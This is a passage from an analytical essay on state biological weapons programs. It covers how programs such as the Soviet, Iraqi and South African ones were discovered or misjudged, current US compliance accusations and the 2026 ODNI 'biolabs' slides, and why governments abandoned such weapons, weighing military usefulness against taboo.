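Different programs faced different kinds of obstacles. The Americans' main early problem was *knowledge*, because nobody could teach them. Iraq and South Africa also had a problem with *people*, because loyalty decided who got important jobs. *Organisational* problems affected all four programs in different ways: scattered authority in the United States, isolation between teams in the Soviet Union, fear in Iraq and neglect in South Africa. *Physical* constraints included the unpredictability of living organisms, which no government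 could avoid, and shortages of equipment and electricity in the Soviet Union. Shortages seem to have mattered less than the other constraints. Soviet laboratories often lacked the most sophisticated equipment, but Smithson says their scientists made up for it with ingenuity and years of work.

### How far does the argument hold?

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who has made a similar argument about nuclear programs, complains in the roundtable that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book never clearly defines success. She replies by pointing to a footnote that defines an effective weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded.

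The ability to make mass-casualty weapons is a poor standard for judging programs that had other goals. Hymans points out that South Africa's program did its main job, which was to supply assassination weapons, and that death squads used them extensively. He adds that the program would have been structured differently if its goals had been more ambitious. It may therefore have stayed small because its aims required nothing larger, rather than because mass-casualty weapons are difficult to make.

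The standard may also understate the danger of programs that fail to meet it. Hymans notes that the Sverdlovsk leak might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that this was an accident with an agent still under development, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. Her distinction is fair, but a program can evidently threaten many lives before it has a weapon an army would accept. Her cases also exclude Japan, whose wartime biological attacks on China were the largest of their kind.

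Hymans also asks how the Soviet program achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as she says. He suggests that its size and disorder may have helped, because scientists in a sprawling bureaucracy could avoid interference from Moscow, while those in Iraq's small program could not avoid Saddam Hussein's. She rejects this, arguing that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous and that South Africa's were left alone and still did poor work. She credits the Soviet Union's existing scientific strength, together with the directors and politicians who found ways around the system.

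Both explanations fit the facts, and the comparison cannot distinguish between them. With about eight factors and only five programs, it can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, wanted a table comparing every program on every factor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the factors interact in complex ways that a table might oversimplify. She may be right, but such complexity also makes it hard to say what result would count against the theory.

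Weak political interest may also explain why past programs failed, especially the American one. A government that shares the doubts of Cross and Carus about the usefulness of these weapons will not spend much on a program or give it a strong manager, so its scientists will learn slowly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework accounts for this by including political priority among its external factors. But a new leader can change a program's priority in a day, while a team may need years to acquire the skills it lacks.

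The podcast's host raised a related worry that the next government to try might have better managers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that secrecy leads governments to prefer loyalty to competence. The Manhattan Project suggests that this is a strong tendency with exceptions. It was highly secret, yet it gathered excellent scientists at Los Alamos. Montgomery notes that Oppenheimer kept bureaucracy there to a minimum and brought the different parts of the work together. However, it was a wartime project with enormous resources, and it didn't have to hide from inspectors or treaty partners. A government breaking the BWC in peacetime would find it harder to gather so many prominent scientists unnoticed.

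Montgomery concludes from the book that if these weapons are so difficult to make, perhaps other countries should let hostile governments waste their money trying. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees, partly because ignoring a violation would undermine the ban. She also does not think the barriers are permanent. Both superpowers did produce biological weapons, and a government left undisturbed for long enough might create the stable conditions its scientists need.

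## How were secret programs discovered, and how were they missed?

Governments have usually discovered biological weapons programs through a defector, a trade record, an accident, a suspicious building, or papers that somebody kept, and rarely by finding the weapons. They have often learned of them years late. The Soviet Union joined the BWC in 1975 and violated it for 14 years before a defector gave Western governments a clear account of its program.

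Time matters to *q*, the chance of exposure in the inequality from the opening section, because that chance builds up over the life of a program. If the chance of exposure in any one year is *r*, and each year is independent of the others, then over *n* years

*q* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a program had a 5 percent chance of being exposed each year, it would have about an even chance of exposure within 14 years, but only a 14 percent chance within three. The 5 percent is only an illustration. Nobody can estimate the annual chance, *r*, well, because undiscovered programs are missing from the record.

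### The Soviet Union

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. The Soviet authorities blamed infected meat. Rumours of an accident at a military laboratory reached the West through Russian émigrés, and in March 1980 the US government asked Moscow for an explanation. The official story was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in the region's livestock and some animals had died.

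Doctors could have quickly determined whether the victims had eaten infected meat or inhaled the bacteria. People who eat infected meat usually develop anthrax in the gut, while people who inhale the bacteria develop it in the chest. But the KGB confiscated the hospital records, and no foreign scientist could visit the city. The US government concluded that the outbreak had started at a biological weapons facility. Some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the meat explanation plausible. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States to present it in person. By about 1990 Moscow had begun to offer only "a few more details", according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a history of American findings on the subject.

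Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, provided the evidence that ended the dispute. They had hidden tissue samples and notes from their autopsies, and their findings, published in 1993, showed that the damage was in the victims' chests. Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and again in 1993 to interview families and map where each victim had been. On 2 April 1979, most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line. The team's 1994 paper in *Science*, published 15 years after the outbreak, showed that the US government had been right about the source.

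Even a correct explanation of the Sverdlovsk outbreak revealed little about the rest of the Soviet program, because it concerned one military site and most of the program's staff worked in institutes that looked civilian. Western governments learned about those institutes from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one in Leningrad, who defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. He described a network far larger than Western analysts had thought. Cross and Carus write that US intelligence had "grossly underestimated" the Soviet effort, and that a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called this the worst American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

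Doubts about the weapons' usefulness may have contributed to that failure, because an analyst who shared them would have had no reason to look for a large program. The doubts may be right in general, but they would have misled analysts about the largest program in history.

After Pasechnik's defection, the British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the supposedly civilian sites. They saw equipment and capacity that civilian work didn't explain, but their hosts denied everything. One of the hosts, Ken Alibek of Biopreparat, joined the Soviet experts' return visit to American sites that December. He had believed that the United States still had a secret program, but he later wrote that he found no sign of one. He left for the United States in 1992 and told officials there what he knew.

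Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed in April 1992 that the Soviet program had existed and said he had ended it. The next month he told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their biological sites to one another's experts. Experts visited civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but the three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military sites, and the process lapsed. As a result, no outsider has confirmed that the military part of the program ended.

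### Iraq

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created a body of inspectors, the UN Special Commission, who could go anywhere in Iraq at short notice. No BWC member has ever accepted inspectors with such powers in peacetime. Iraq first told the inspectors that it had no biological weapons program, and then, in August 1991, that it had done a small amount of military research.

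The inspectors visited the main production plant, Al Hakam, in 1991, within months of arriving. Iraqi officials said it made animal feed. The inspectors had doubts because the plant was remote and unusually well guarded, but they could not disprove this claim from what they saw. They needed almost four years to show what the plant was for.

The decisive evidence came from trade records. The inspectors asked foreign governments and companies what they had sold to Iraq and compared the answers with Iraq's declarations. The records showed that in the late 1980s Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient on which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi officials said the purchases were for hospitals, but hospitals could have used only a small fraction of the amount, and much of the medium was missing. In April 1995 the inspectors told the Security Council that Iraq had not accounted for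 the material and that they had to assume it had gone into weapons work.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who oversaw Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials, presumably afraid of what he would tell, then admitted that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents. They also led inspectors to Kamel's farm, where they said he had hidden crates of documents.

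Inspectors forced Iraq's central admission by comparing its purchases with its declarations before Kamel defected. His defection, which people often credit with exposing the program, showed how far it had gone. The inspectors' work is the best evidence that outsiders can expose a hidden program without an informant, but the circumstances were exceptional. Iraq had just lost a war and was under heavy sanctions, and its suppliers had reason to cooperate.

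### South Africa

South Africa's program was already closing when outsiders began to learn about it in detail. In late 1992 an internal inquiry by General Pierre Steyn alerted President F. W. de Klerk to misconduct in the military's secret units. In 1994 the American and British governments raised the program with South African leaders, mainly because they feared its scientists or files would end up abroad. The public learned little until January 1997, when police arrested Wouter Basson on suspicion of drug dealing and found trunks of program documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era crimes, questioned Basson and several of the program's scientists in 1998.

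None of this would have deterred the government that started the program in 1981, because the risk that mattered to it was exposure while it was still in power, and the program avoided that. Cross and Carus add that South Africa's and Rhodesia's use of biological agents against guerrilla fighters went undetected at the time, and that most of what is known about such covert attacks comes from disclosures years later. A change of government often brings those disclosures.

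Weapons can stay hidden even when a treaty provides for inspections, as the one on chemical weapons does. In May 2026 Syria's new government announced that it had found bombs, rockets and ingredients for the nerve agent sarin that Bashar al-Assad's government had hidden from international inspectors. The find included more than 50 bombs of the type that killed about 100 people in Khan Sheikhoun in 2017, according to the Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from biodefense scholars at George Mason University.

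### Errors in both directions

The Allies overestimated Germany's program and missed the scale of Japan's, even though they had more direct evidence about Japan. Chinese officials reported during the war that Japanese aircraft had spread plague, but Allied governments largely discounted the reports. The evidence about Germany was much weaker, but German science had a formidable reputation, and Allied planners were preparing to fight Germany in Europe. They seem to have relied more on their assumptions about each enemy's capabilities than on witness reports.

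After the war, American investigators learned the truth about Japan's program by interrogating its scientists. The US government kept what they had learned secret and shielded the scientists from prosecution in return for their data. In December 1949 the Soviet Union tried 12 captured Japanese servicemen in Khabarovsk and published the evidence. Western officials dismissed the trial as propaganda. It had many features of a Soviet show trial, but the main charges were true.

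The United States damaged its credibility in 1981, when Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Witnesses in Southeast Asia had described a "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists examined samples of the yellow spots and found that they were largely pollen from wild honeybee droppings. Few independent scientists now accept the charge. At the time, the United States was also making a correct accusation about Sverdlovsk, and some of the same scientists doubted both.

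The most damaging mistake was about Iraq. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and an active program. They relied heavily on an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany and claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories. The agencies never questioned him properly before the war and depended on German summaries of his statements. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the Security Council in February 2003. The United States and its allies invaded the next month and found no such laboratories. In 2011 the engineer admitted he had made them up.

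The American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded after the invasion that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and abandoned the program by 1996. But Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret and kept few records, so it could not prove that they were gone. Western analysts remembered how much Iraq had hidden before 1995 and treated the gaps in its records as further concealment. Kamel had told UN inspectors in August 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but American officials who cited his defection before the war as proof of Iraqi deceit left that out. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

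The table shows which kind of trace mattered in each case.

| Case | Trace that mattered most | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | People: interrogations after the war | Chinese reports of attacks, which the Allies discounted |
| Soviet Union | People: Pasechnik and Alibek | The accident at Sverdlovsk; buildings that visitors saw in 1991 |
| Iraq, to 1995 | Purchases: suppliers' sales records | The building at Al Hakam; documents after Kamel's defection |
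| South Africa | Documents: the files in Basson's trunks | People: testimony in 1998 |
| Iraq, 2003 (false alarm) | People: an informant who lied | Missing records of the weapons' destruction |

People exposed the Japanese and Soviet programs, but a person was also the main source of the error about Iraq in 2003. Pasechnik and Curveball were both defectors with technical backgrounds and alarming stories, and intelligence officers could not check either story just by looking at a building. Western governments tested Pasechnik's account by sending experts to the sites and later by comparing it with Alibek's. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no sign of a biological program, but the US government had largely made up its mind. Informants have to come from a program's staff, so a program with fewer people may produce fewer informants.

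### Today's American accusations

The most detailed public accusations come from the US government. The U.S. Department of State's annual report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), covers activities during 2024. It uses "violation" for Russia and North Korea, meaning that the United States has determined that they broke their obligations. It uses "compliance concern" for Iran and China, meaning that the United States has reason to suspect a breach but has not reached a conclusion because the facts or the law are uncertain.

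The department judges that the Soviet program "was absorbed, not dismantled", and that Russia can now produce biological agents and use them for a range of military purposes. The evidence it gives publicly is mostly about secrecy and buildings. Russia is renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once worked on viral weapons. Russia has also made it a crime to disclose information about the old program. Each year it reports "nothing new to declare" about its biodefense research in the confidence-building measures (CBMs), an exchange of information among BWC members that nobody checks. A government hiding an offensive program would probably do all of these things, but so might one that is secretive about its defences and ashamed of its past. If stronger evidence exists, it is probably in the report's classified annexes.

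A separate accusation against Russia depends on evidence from a victim's body. The opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. According to the Pandora Report, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden later said jointly that epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, had killed him, and that the Kremlin was responsible. Evidence like this is more direct than a renovated building, but it appears only after somebody has used the weapon, and it does little to show whether the army has a program.

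The department is just as firm about North Korea, which it says has a "dedicated, national-level" offensive program and has had the capability since at least the 1960s. Most of its details are about capability, such as published North Korean claims about gene editing, and would be weak evidence of a program on their own. North Korea has submitted only one CBM report, in 1990, in which it said it had nothing relevant to report.

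Iran's case is closer to hedging. The department believes that Iran still intends to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and that it could turn legitimate research into the ability to make weapons if its leaders asked. But the department does not know whether those leaders have ordered anyone to preserve that option. This matters because it defines a biological warfare program as "a leadership-approved effort". Iran has said in past CBM reports that it has no biodefense program and has done only some defensive studies.

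The department makes a stronger claim about China's past than about its present. It believes that China had an offensive program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, despite joining the BWC in 1984, and has never disclosed it. It is now concerned about research by Chinese military medical institutions on toxins, including marine toxins, and on other biotechnology with possible weapons uses. Such research could serve medicine or defence, and the department does not say that it broke the treaty. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a statement of official policy, that China has always stood for the complete prohibition and destruction of weapons of mass destruction.

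In the section on China, the department also writes that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications, but it gives no example of China having done so. The Washington Times (2025) nonetheless wrote that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort", which presents a probable capability as actual use. The department may have encouraged that reading by putting the remark under the heading "Conduct giving rise to compliance concerns", although being able to use a tool is not conduct. Scientists in many countries could use publicly available tools in the same way, so the remark is almost no evidence of China's intentions.

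American findings on compliance with the BWC have changed over the years, and outsiders cannot easily tell how far new evidence explains the changes. In January 1984, the US government reported for the first time that the Soviet Union was violating the convention. Its 2012 report called it "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations, and the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* attributed that edition's approach to the Obama administration's policy preferences. Russia was the only country in the 2018 report's chapter on the BWC, and the State Department added others in 2019, according to a comparison by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. During the first Trump administration, the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* complained that the department offered little evidence for its charges.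 Both critics suspected that politics had shaped the findings, though they come from opposite sides of the arms control debate.

The findings could be right despite political influence. The accusation about Sverdlovsk served American policy in the 1980s and was correct. But the public cannot check the department's reasoning the way other scientists could check Meselson's map, and the mistakes about Iraq also began as confident official judgments based on secret sources.

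### Russia's accusations and the 2026 documents

Russia has made accusations of its own, mainly about laboratories in Ukraine that received American money. The money came from a Pentagon program that grew out of efforts to secure weapons and materials left over from the Soviet Union. Under a 2005 agreement, the program paid for better security at Ukrainian laboratories that kept dangerous microbes, and for better detection of outbreaks. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which runs it, describes the work as entirely peaceful in its fact sheet *Ukraine Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* and says that the program supported 46 laboratories and other facilities.

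After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that these laboratories were part of an American biological weapons program. A UN official told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such program. Russia then used the BWC's consultation procedure, and the treaty's members met in Geneva that August and September. Ukraine and the United States described their cooperation and answered questions, but the members could not agree on a conclusion. Russia next asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted in favour, three members voted against, and ten abstained.

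Each side can claim that the outcome supports it. *Kyiv comments on US intelligence chief's claims about "US biolabs" in Ukraine* (Kutielieva and Tyshchenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry says international bodies have repeatedly debunked the accusations, and calls on others to rely on the results of the consultations. The consultations neither upheld nor formally rejected Russia's charge. The better reason to disbelieve it is that Russia had months to present evidence of weapons work to an audience that included friendly governments, and did not persuade most of them even to call for an investigation.

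In 2026 the American government lent support to the accusations. That March, in its annual threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, had cautioned against "thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens us". But on 12 June ODNI's director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced "new evidence" that the United States had paid for more than 120 "biolabs" in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. In the press release, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), she said that powerful people had covered up the laboratories' existence, and that some of the laboratories had done dangerous gain-of-function research, which alters microbes in ways that can make them more harmful or contagious.

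The evidence consisted of four ODNI slides. The readable parts list diseases whose microbes the Ukrainian laboratories are supposed to have stored, and give the cost of building several of the laboratories, between about $1.7 million and $3.5 million each. One slide is almost entirely blacked out. A line still readable on it mentions Russia's accusation that the United States had done weapons work in a basement laboratory, but gives no evidence for it. Raymond (2026) points out in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'* that the released material mentions neither the 120 laboratories nor gain-of-function research.

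American funding for the laboratories was also public. Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's Not-So-Shocking Revelation of U.S.-Funded Veterinary Biolabs in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Pentagon published the total, about $200 million since 2005, in March 2022. Kutielieva and Tyshchenko found that the accompanying map of Ukraine put Kyiv in the wrong place and showed Zakarpattia, a region, as a city. The Pandora Report adds that none of the slides came from a finished intelligence assessment and that two came directly from a Russian disinformation briefing.

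The slides contain some true information. Ukraine has laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, the United States paid for some of them, and a laboratory in a war zone could be damaged or captured. *Tulsi Gabbard biolab report feeds Russian state anti-Ukraine media narratives* (2026), an analysis by DisinfoWatch, a group that tracks disinformation, argues that the release arranged such facts so that they seemed to confirm a false conclusion. The risk that fighting might release a stored microbe is a reason to protect a laboratory, and it would exist even if the laboratory only diagnosed sick cattle.

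The release may do lasting harm to the credibility of American accusations, including sound ones. ODNI's director has to concur in the State Department's compliance findings, so the office that released the slides also endorses the charges against Russia and North Korea. In 1949 Western officials dismissed true charges about Japan largely because of who made them, and other governments could now dismiss a true American charge for the same reason.

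## Why did states give their programs up?

Western governments ended their biological weapons programs voluntarily, and according to Cross and Carus, all of those programs were over by the end of the 1960s. Elsewhere, programs usually ended when the government running them lost a war or lost power. The best-documented case is President Richard Nixon's decision in November 1969 to renounce biological weapons, because the US government has declassified many of the memos that led to it.

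### The American decision

Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a study of the American chemical and biological weapons programs on 30 April 1969, because critics of the Vietnam War had started to attack them and he expected the criticism to grow. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) traces what followed through declassified memos. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the study on 28 May. It required several departments and agencies to examine the threat from other countries, the purpose of the American weapons, and whether the United States should finally ratify the Geneva Protocol.

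Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, called his administration's review of chemical and biological weapons the first thorough one at the presidential level. He had sat on the National Security Council for eight years as Eisenhower's vice president, and he recalled that any appraisal of these weapons was "really considered taboo". If he remembered correctly, officials' reluctance to discuss the program had helped protect it from scrutiny.

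One of the main arguments against the US biological weapons program was that the weapons' military value was doubtful. Matthew Meselson sent Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, papers arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. Another argument was that the United States already had a nuclear deterrent. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president saying that the country would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

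Critics also warned that American work on biological weapons would encourage other countries to develop them. A cheap weapon that could kill on a large scale would add little to a nuclear-armed country's power, but it might allow a much weaker country to threaten the United States. On this view, the United States had more to lose than to gain by proving that biological weapons worked. The inequality in the opening section leaves out this effect because it holds other governments' choices fixed.

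By the autumn, the president's civilian advisers put up little resistance to ending the program. That summer, a panel of scientists had recommended that the government stop buying material for offensive work and destroy its stocks. Laird wanted to keep only research for defence and research to guard against technological surprise, and State Department staff advised the secretary of state to support him. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an official list of the documents, describes the National Security Council's final meeting on the review as mainly about chemical weapons, so the biological question was probably close to settled by then.

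Nixon announced the decision on 25 November. Under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the United States renounced lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and limited its program to defensive research. The memorandum still allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where defence required it. It also committed the country to the principles of a British draft treaty that became the basis of the BWC.

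In public, Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. But most of the agents in the US arsenal did not spread readily from person to person. Politics also played a part in Nixon's decision to give up the weapons. Wampler reports that he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, the previous president, could not have done it. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

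The program's technical problems do not seem to have been decisive. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the program, describes it as having "finally reached fruition" just when Nixon ended it. That assessment is more favorable than Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's, but both are consistent with the argument from nuclear deterrence, because even a biological weapon that worked well would have been of little use to a government that already had a better deterrent.

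The November order left the status of toxins unclear, and officials disagreed about whether they counted as biological or chemical weapons. The army had 23,000 cartridges filled with one lethal toxin, and smaller stocks of others. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought only one of these toxins, an incapacitating one, was worth further research. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins as well, including synthetic ones, and over the next few years the military destroyed its stocks.

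In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. The agency had worked with the army's biological laboratory since 1952 on materials for assassinations. So the arguments that persuaded Nixon to give up a military arsenal did not necessarily persuade officials who wanted these agents for killing individuals, because a nuclear deterrent cannot replace them for that purpose.

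### Nuclear weapons, defeat and changes of government

The dates support Cross and Carus's view that Britain and France, too, came to rely on nuclear weapons instead of biological ones. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and had ended its offensive biological work by the end of the 1950s. France tested its first bomb in 1960, and its biological program was over by the end of the 1960s. The BWC cannot explain either decision, because it did not yet exist. Britain proposed the treaty only after giving up its own biological weapons, and France did not join until 1984.

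Iraq gave up its program under much greater pressure. Saddam Hussein's government had abandoned it by 1996, the year UN inspectors supervised the demolition of the Al Hakam plant. He ruled until 2003, so regime change explains Iraq's decision poorly, although Cross and Carus attribute the end of the Iraqi, South African and Rhodesian programs largely to it. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraqi leaders had come to see the program as a liability, since its discovery could ruin their chances of getting sanctions lifted. Defeat and inspection had made both *q*, the chance of exposure, and *L*, the loss from it, very large, so Iraq's leaders had reason to give up the program even if they didn't think the weapons were useless or wrong.

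Regime change explains the end of Rhodesia's program better than the end of South Africa's. Rhodesia's program ended with white-minority rule in 1980. In South Africa, the white-minority government closed the program itself in 1993, a year before the election that brought Nelson Mandela to power. By then its war in Angola was over and it was negotiating with the African National Congress, whose supporters had been among the program's targets. The government was about to share power with these opponents, so it had little use for a weapon to kill them.

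### The Soviet choice to continue

The Soviet Union expanded its biological program as the BWC came into force, even though it had a huge nuclear arsenal and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official texts. A nuclear deterrent may have made it easier for Western governments to give up biological weapons, but it was not enough to make every nuclear-armed government do so.

Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating. Wampler lists several reasons for this suspicion, including the CIA's hidden stock, Nixon's order, which left room for research into offensive uses, and a retired American general's claim in 1964 that a biological attack could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. At least some of the suspicion was sincere, since Ken Alibek held it until he visited the American sites in 1991. But the discovery of the CIA's stock can't have caused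 the Soviet expansion, because the stock became public only in 1975, after Moscow had started to build new institutes.

Soviet leaders were also told that new science would make biological weapons much more valuable. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded Leonid Brezhnev's government that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapon. He also wanted military money to rebuild a field that Trofim Lysenko's influence had badly damaged. The Soviet government therefore kept its program, whereas Nixon had given up the American one a few years earlier, after his advisers told him that it added little to the weapons he already had.

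### Low usefulness or taboo?

Cross and Carus think so few states have acquired or used biological weapons because the weapons have limited military use, much more than because of moral disapproval. They think this limited usefulness also made the BWC easy to accept, especially since signing could earn a government some diplomatic credit. Britain proposed the treaty after it had abandoned its own program, which fits this account.

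Their main evidence is that armies have hardly ever used biological weapons. They reason that if the weapons were useful, states at war would have had an incentive to use them, yet Japan's attacks on China are the only large-scale case. But a taboo would also produce a long record of non-use. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though the governments that own them do not regard them as useless.

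Cross and Carus also argue that the norm against biological weapons has faced increasing challenges, but the number of programs has not risen. They suggest that if the norm had been holding states back, its erosion should have led to more programs. But they conclude in the same article that the norm remains intact, so it may never have weakened enough to test their argument. A new program could also stay hidden for years.

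In her essay for NTI, Michelle Bentley argues that a taboo restrains states independently of their strategic interests. She describes it as combining disgust, stigma and what she calls fetishization, or treating the weapon as an exceptional danger. Disease provokes a special disgust because it is invisible, invades the body and reverses the work of medicine. Governments then treat a weapon made from it as abnormal and condemn anyone who has one.

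Bentley argues partly by elimination that a taboo keeps states from using biological weapons. Some analysts consider these weapons potent and accessible. If they are right, or even might be, then uselessness cannot explain why states refrain, and she concludes that the taboo must. That conclusion doesn't follow, because fear of exposure, fear of retaliation and the difficulty of making a working weapon could each hold back a government that felt no disgust.

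She has documentary evidence too. The BWC calls the use of these weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", and James Leonard, an American ambassador who worked on the treaty, said the United States wanted to "get a norm" on the books. But a country that has just given up a weapon has a selfish reason to want a norm against it, because the norm might restrain its rivals.

The 1969 decision is a better comparison because Nixon dealt with chemical and biological weapons on the same day. He used the phrase "repugnant to the conscience of mankind" while discussing chemical weapons and the Geneva Protocol. Yet under his order the United States kept a chemical arsenal to deter chemical attacks and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Repugnance was evidently not enough to make him give up a weapon that his government thought it needed.

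Bentley could reply that disease is more disgusting than poison. Nixon's decision to give up toxins as well fits poorly with that reply, because toxins are poisons. The decision doesn't clearly support Cross and Carus either. Nixon's main public objection to biological weapons was that they could cause epidemics, which toxins cannot do. The Joint Chiefs saw little use for most of the toxins, but Nixon may also have feared that keeping any would make his earlier announcement look insincere.

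The two theories differ on what would happen if biological weapons became more useful, as they might if AI helped make them more reliable or precise. If Cross and Carus are right, some governments would start programs, and support for the ban would weaken as governments saw what they were giving up. An improvement that served only one purpose might affect only the governments that had that purpose. If Bentley is right, most governments would still refuse, and a more effective way of spreading disease might even strengthen their disgust. The governments that did start programs would be those whose leaders had never shared the taboo.

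The Soviet expansion is the closest thing to a historical test, and it supports Cross and Carus. The Soviet government became convinced that biological weapons were about to improve, and it pursued them despite a ban it had just helped create. But this is a single case, and the government had already run a program for decades. In any state that had a program, the taboo, if it existed, had already failed to prevent it. The history of abandoned programs therefore provides little evidence of how strongly a taboo affects the many states that never had a program.

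Carus counts three governments that considered a program and declined, and their records would be better evidence. If officials compared costs and military benefits before saying no, that would support the argument from usefulness. If ministers refused to have the subject studied, or rejected a favourable study because they found the weapon abhorrent, that would support Bentley. Researchers could also look for governments that turned down biological weapons but kept another weapon their own experts thought less effective.

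Assassinations show how hard it can be to separate the explanations. Cross and Carus know of only one case in which anyone considered using an infectious agent rather than a toxin. A security service might avoid infectious agents because it finds disease repellent, or because a poison acts more predictably and will not spread.

Usefulness and taboo may also affect each other. Officers who find a weapon disgusting are unlikely to train with it or plan for its use, and without training and plans it will be of little use to them. The taboo could therefore explain part of the low usefulness that Cross and Carus observe. Bentley wants governments to strengthen the taboo deliberately. Her model is the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which its supporters designed partly to stigmatise them. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, so it is not yet evidence that stigma can lead a government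 to give up a weapon it values.

### Weapons that could start a pandemic

Emma Curran and Nir Eyal take the argument from usefulness furthest, in another NTI essay. They consider only the worst case, a future pathogen that is highly lethal, highly contagious and able to evade immunity. They argue that a state that released one far away should expect it to spread back and kill its own citizens and leaders. If rivals understand this, they will not believe a threat to release it, so the weapon cannot deter them. They also have no reason to build one in reply, since neither side could use it without harming itself. The weapon would only expose its owner to the risk of an accident or theft. Curran and Eyal therefore propose that international organisations make sure every government knows this, and knows that the others know it too.

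Curran and Eyal argue that a state could not quickly make its threat believable by appearing reckless, because a reputation for ignoring its own people's survival takes years of behaviour that badly harms the state. A state could instead commit itself to automatic release if an enemy attacked, but then a false alarm could destroy the state. If it kept a way to stop the release, its enemies would expect it to do so, and the threat would no longer be believable.

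The strongest objection is that a state that could protect its own population, for example with a vaccine, might expect to suffer far less than its enemy. Curran and Eyal doubt that any government could secretly develop a highly reliable vaccine and give it to everyone. They add that even if the vaccine protected 97 percent of people, the other 3 percent could die. In a country of 50 million, that would mean 1.5 million deaths, and the country's allies and trading partners would also suffer enormous losses.

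They concede that this answer has limits. Such losses might not deter a government that believed its people faced extermination, or a ruler who faced defeat and death and cared little about what happened afterwards. A vaccine that failed only a fraction of a percent of the time would make the weapon more tempting. The argument is strongest in peacetime, when a secure government is deciding whether to start a program, and weakest in a desperate war, when such a weapon would be most dangerous.

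Experts disagree about what governments concluded from COVID-19. Cross and Carus think the pandemic made the deliberate release of a contagious pathogen less attractive, because it showed that nobody could control or predict the spread. Yassif, Korol and Kane worry that the pandemic may have made it more attractive by showing how much damage a pathogen can do. Both could be right about different governments, but neither essay includes evidence of what any government concluded.

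The Soviet program is a reason not to rely too heavily on the argument. Soviet scientists made a weapon from smallpox, which spreads from person to person. Smallpox is less extreme than the pathogens Curran and Eyal have in mind, and an effective vaccine gave the Soviet Union some protection. But the Soviet government kept working with the virus for years after Nixon publicly warned in 1969 that biological weapons might cause global epidemics.

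## Can AI replace the experience that programs lacked?

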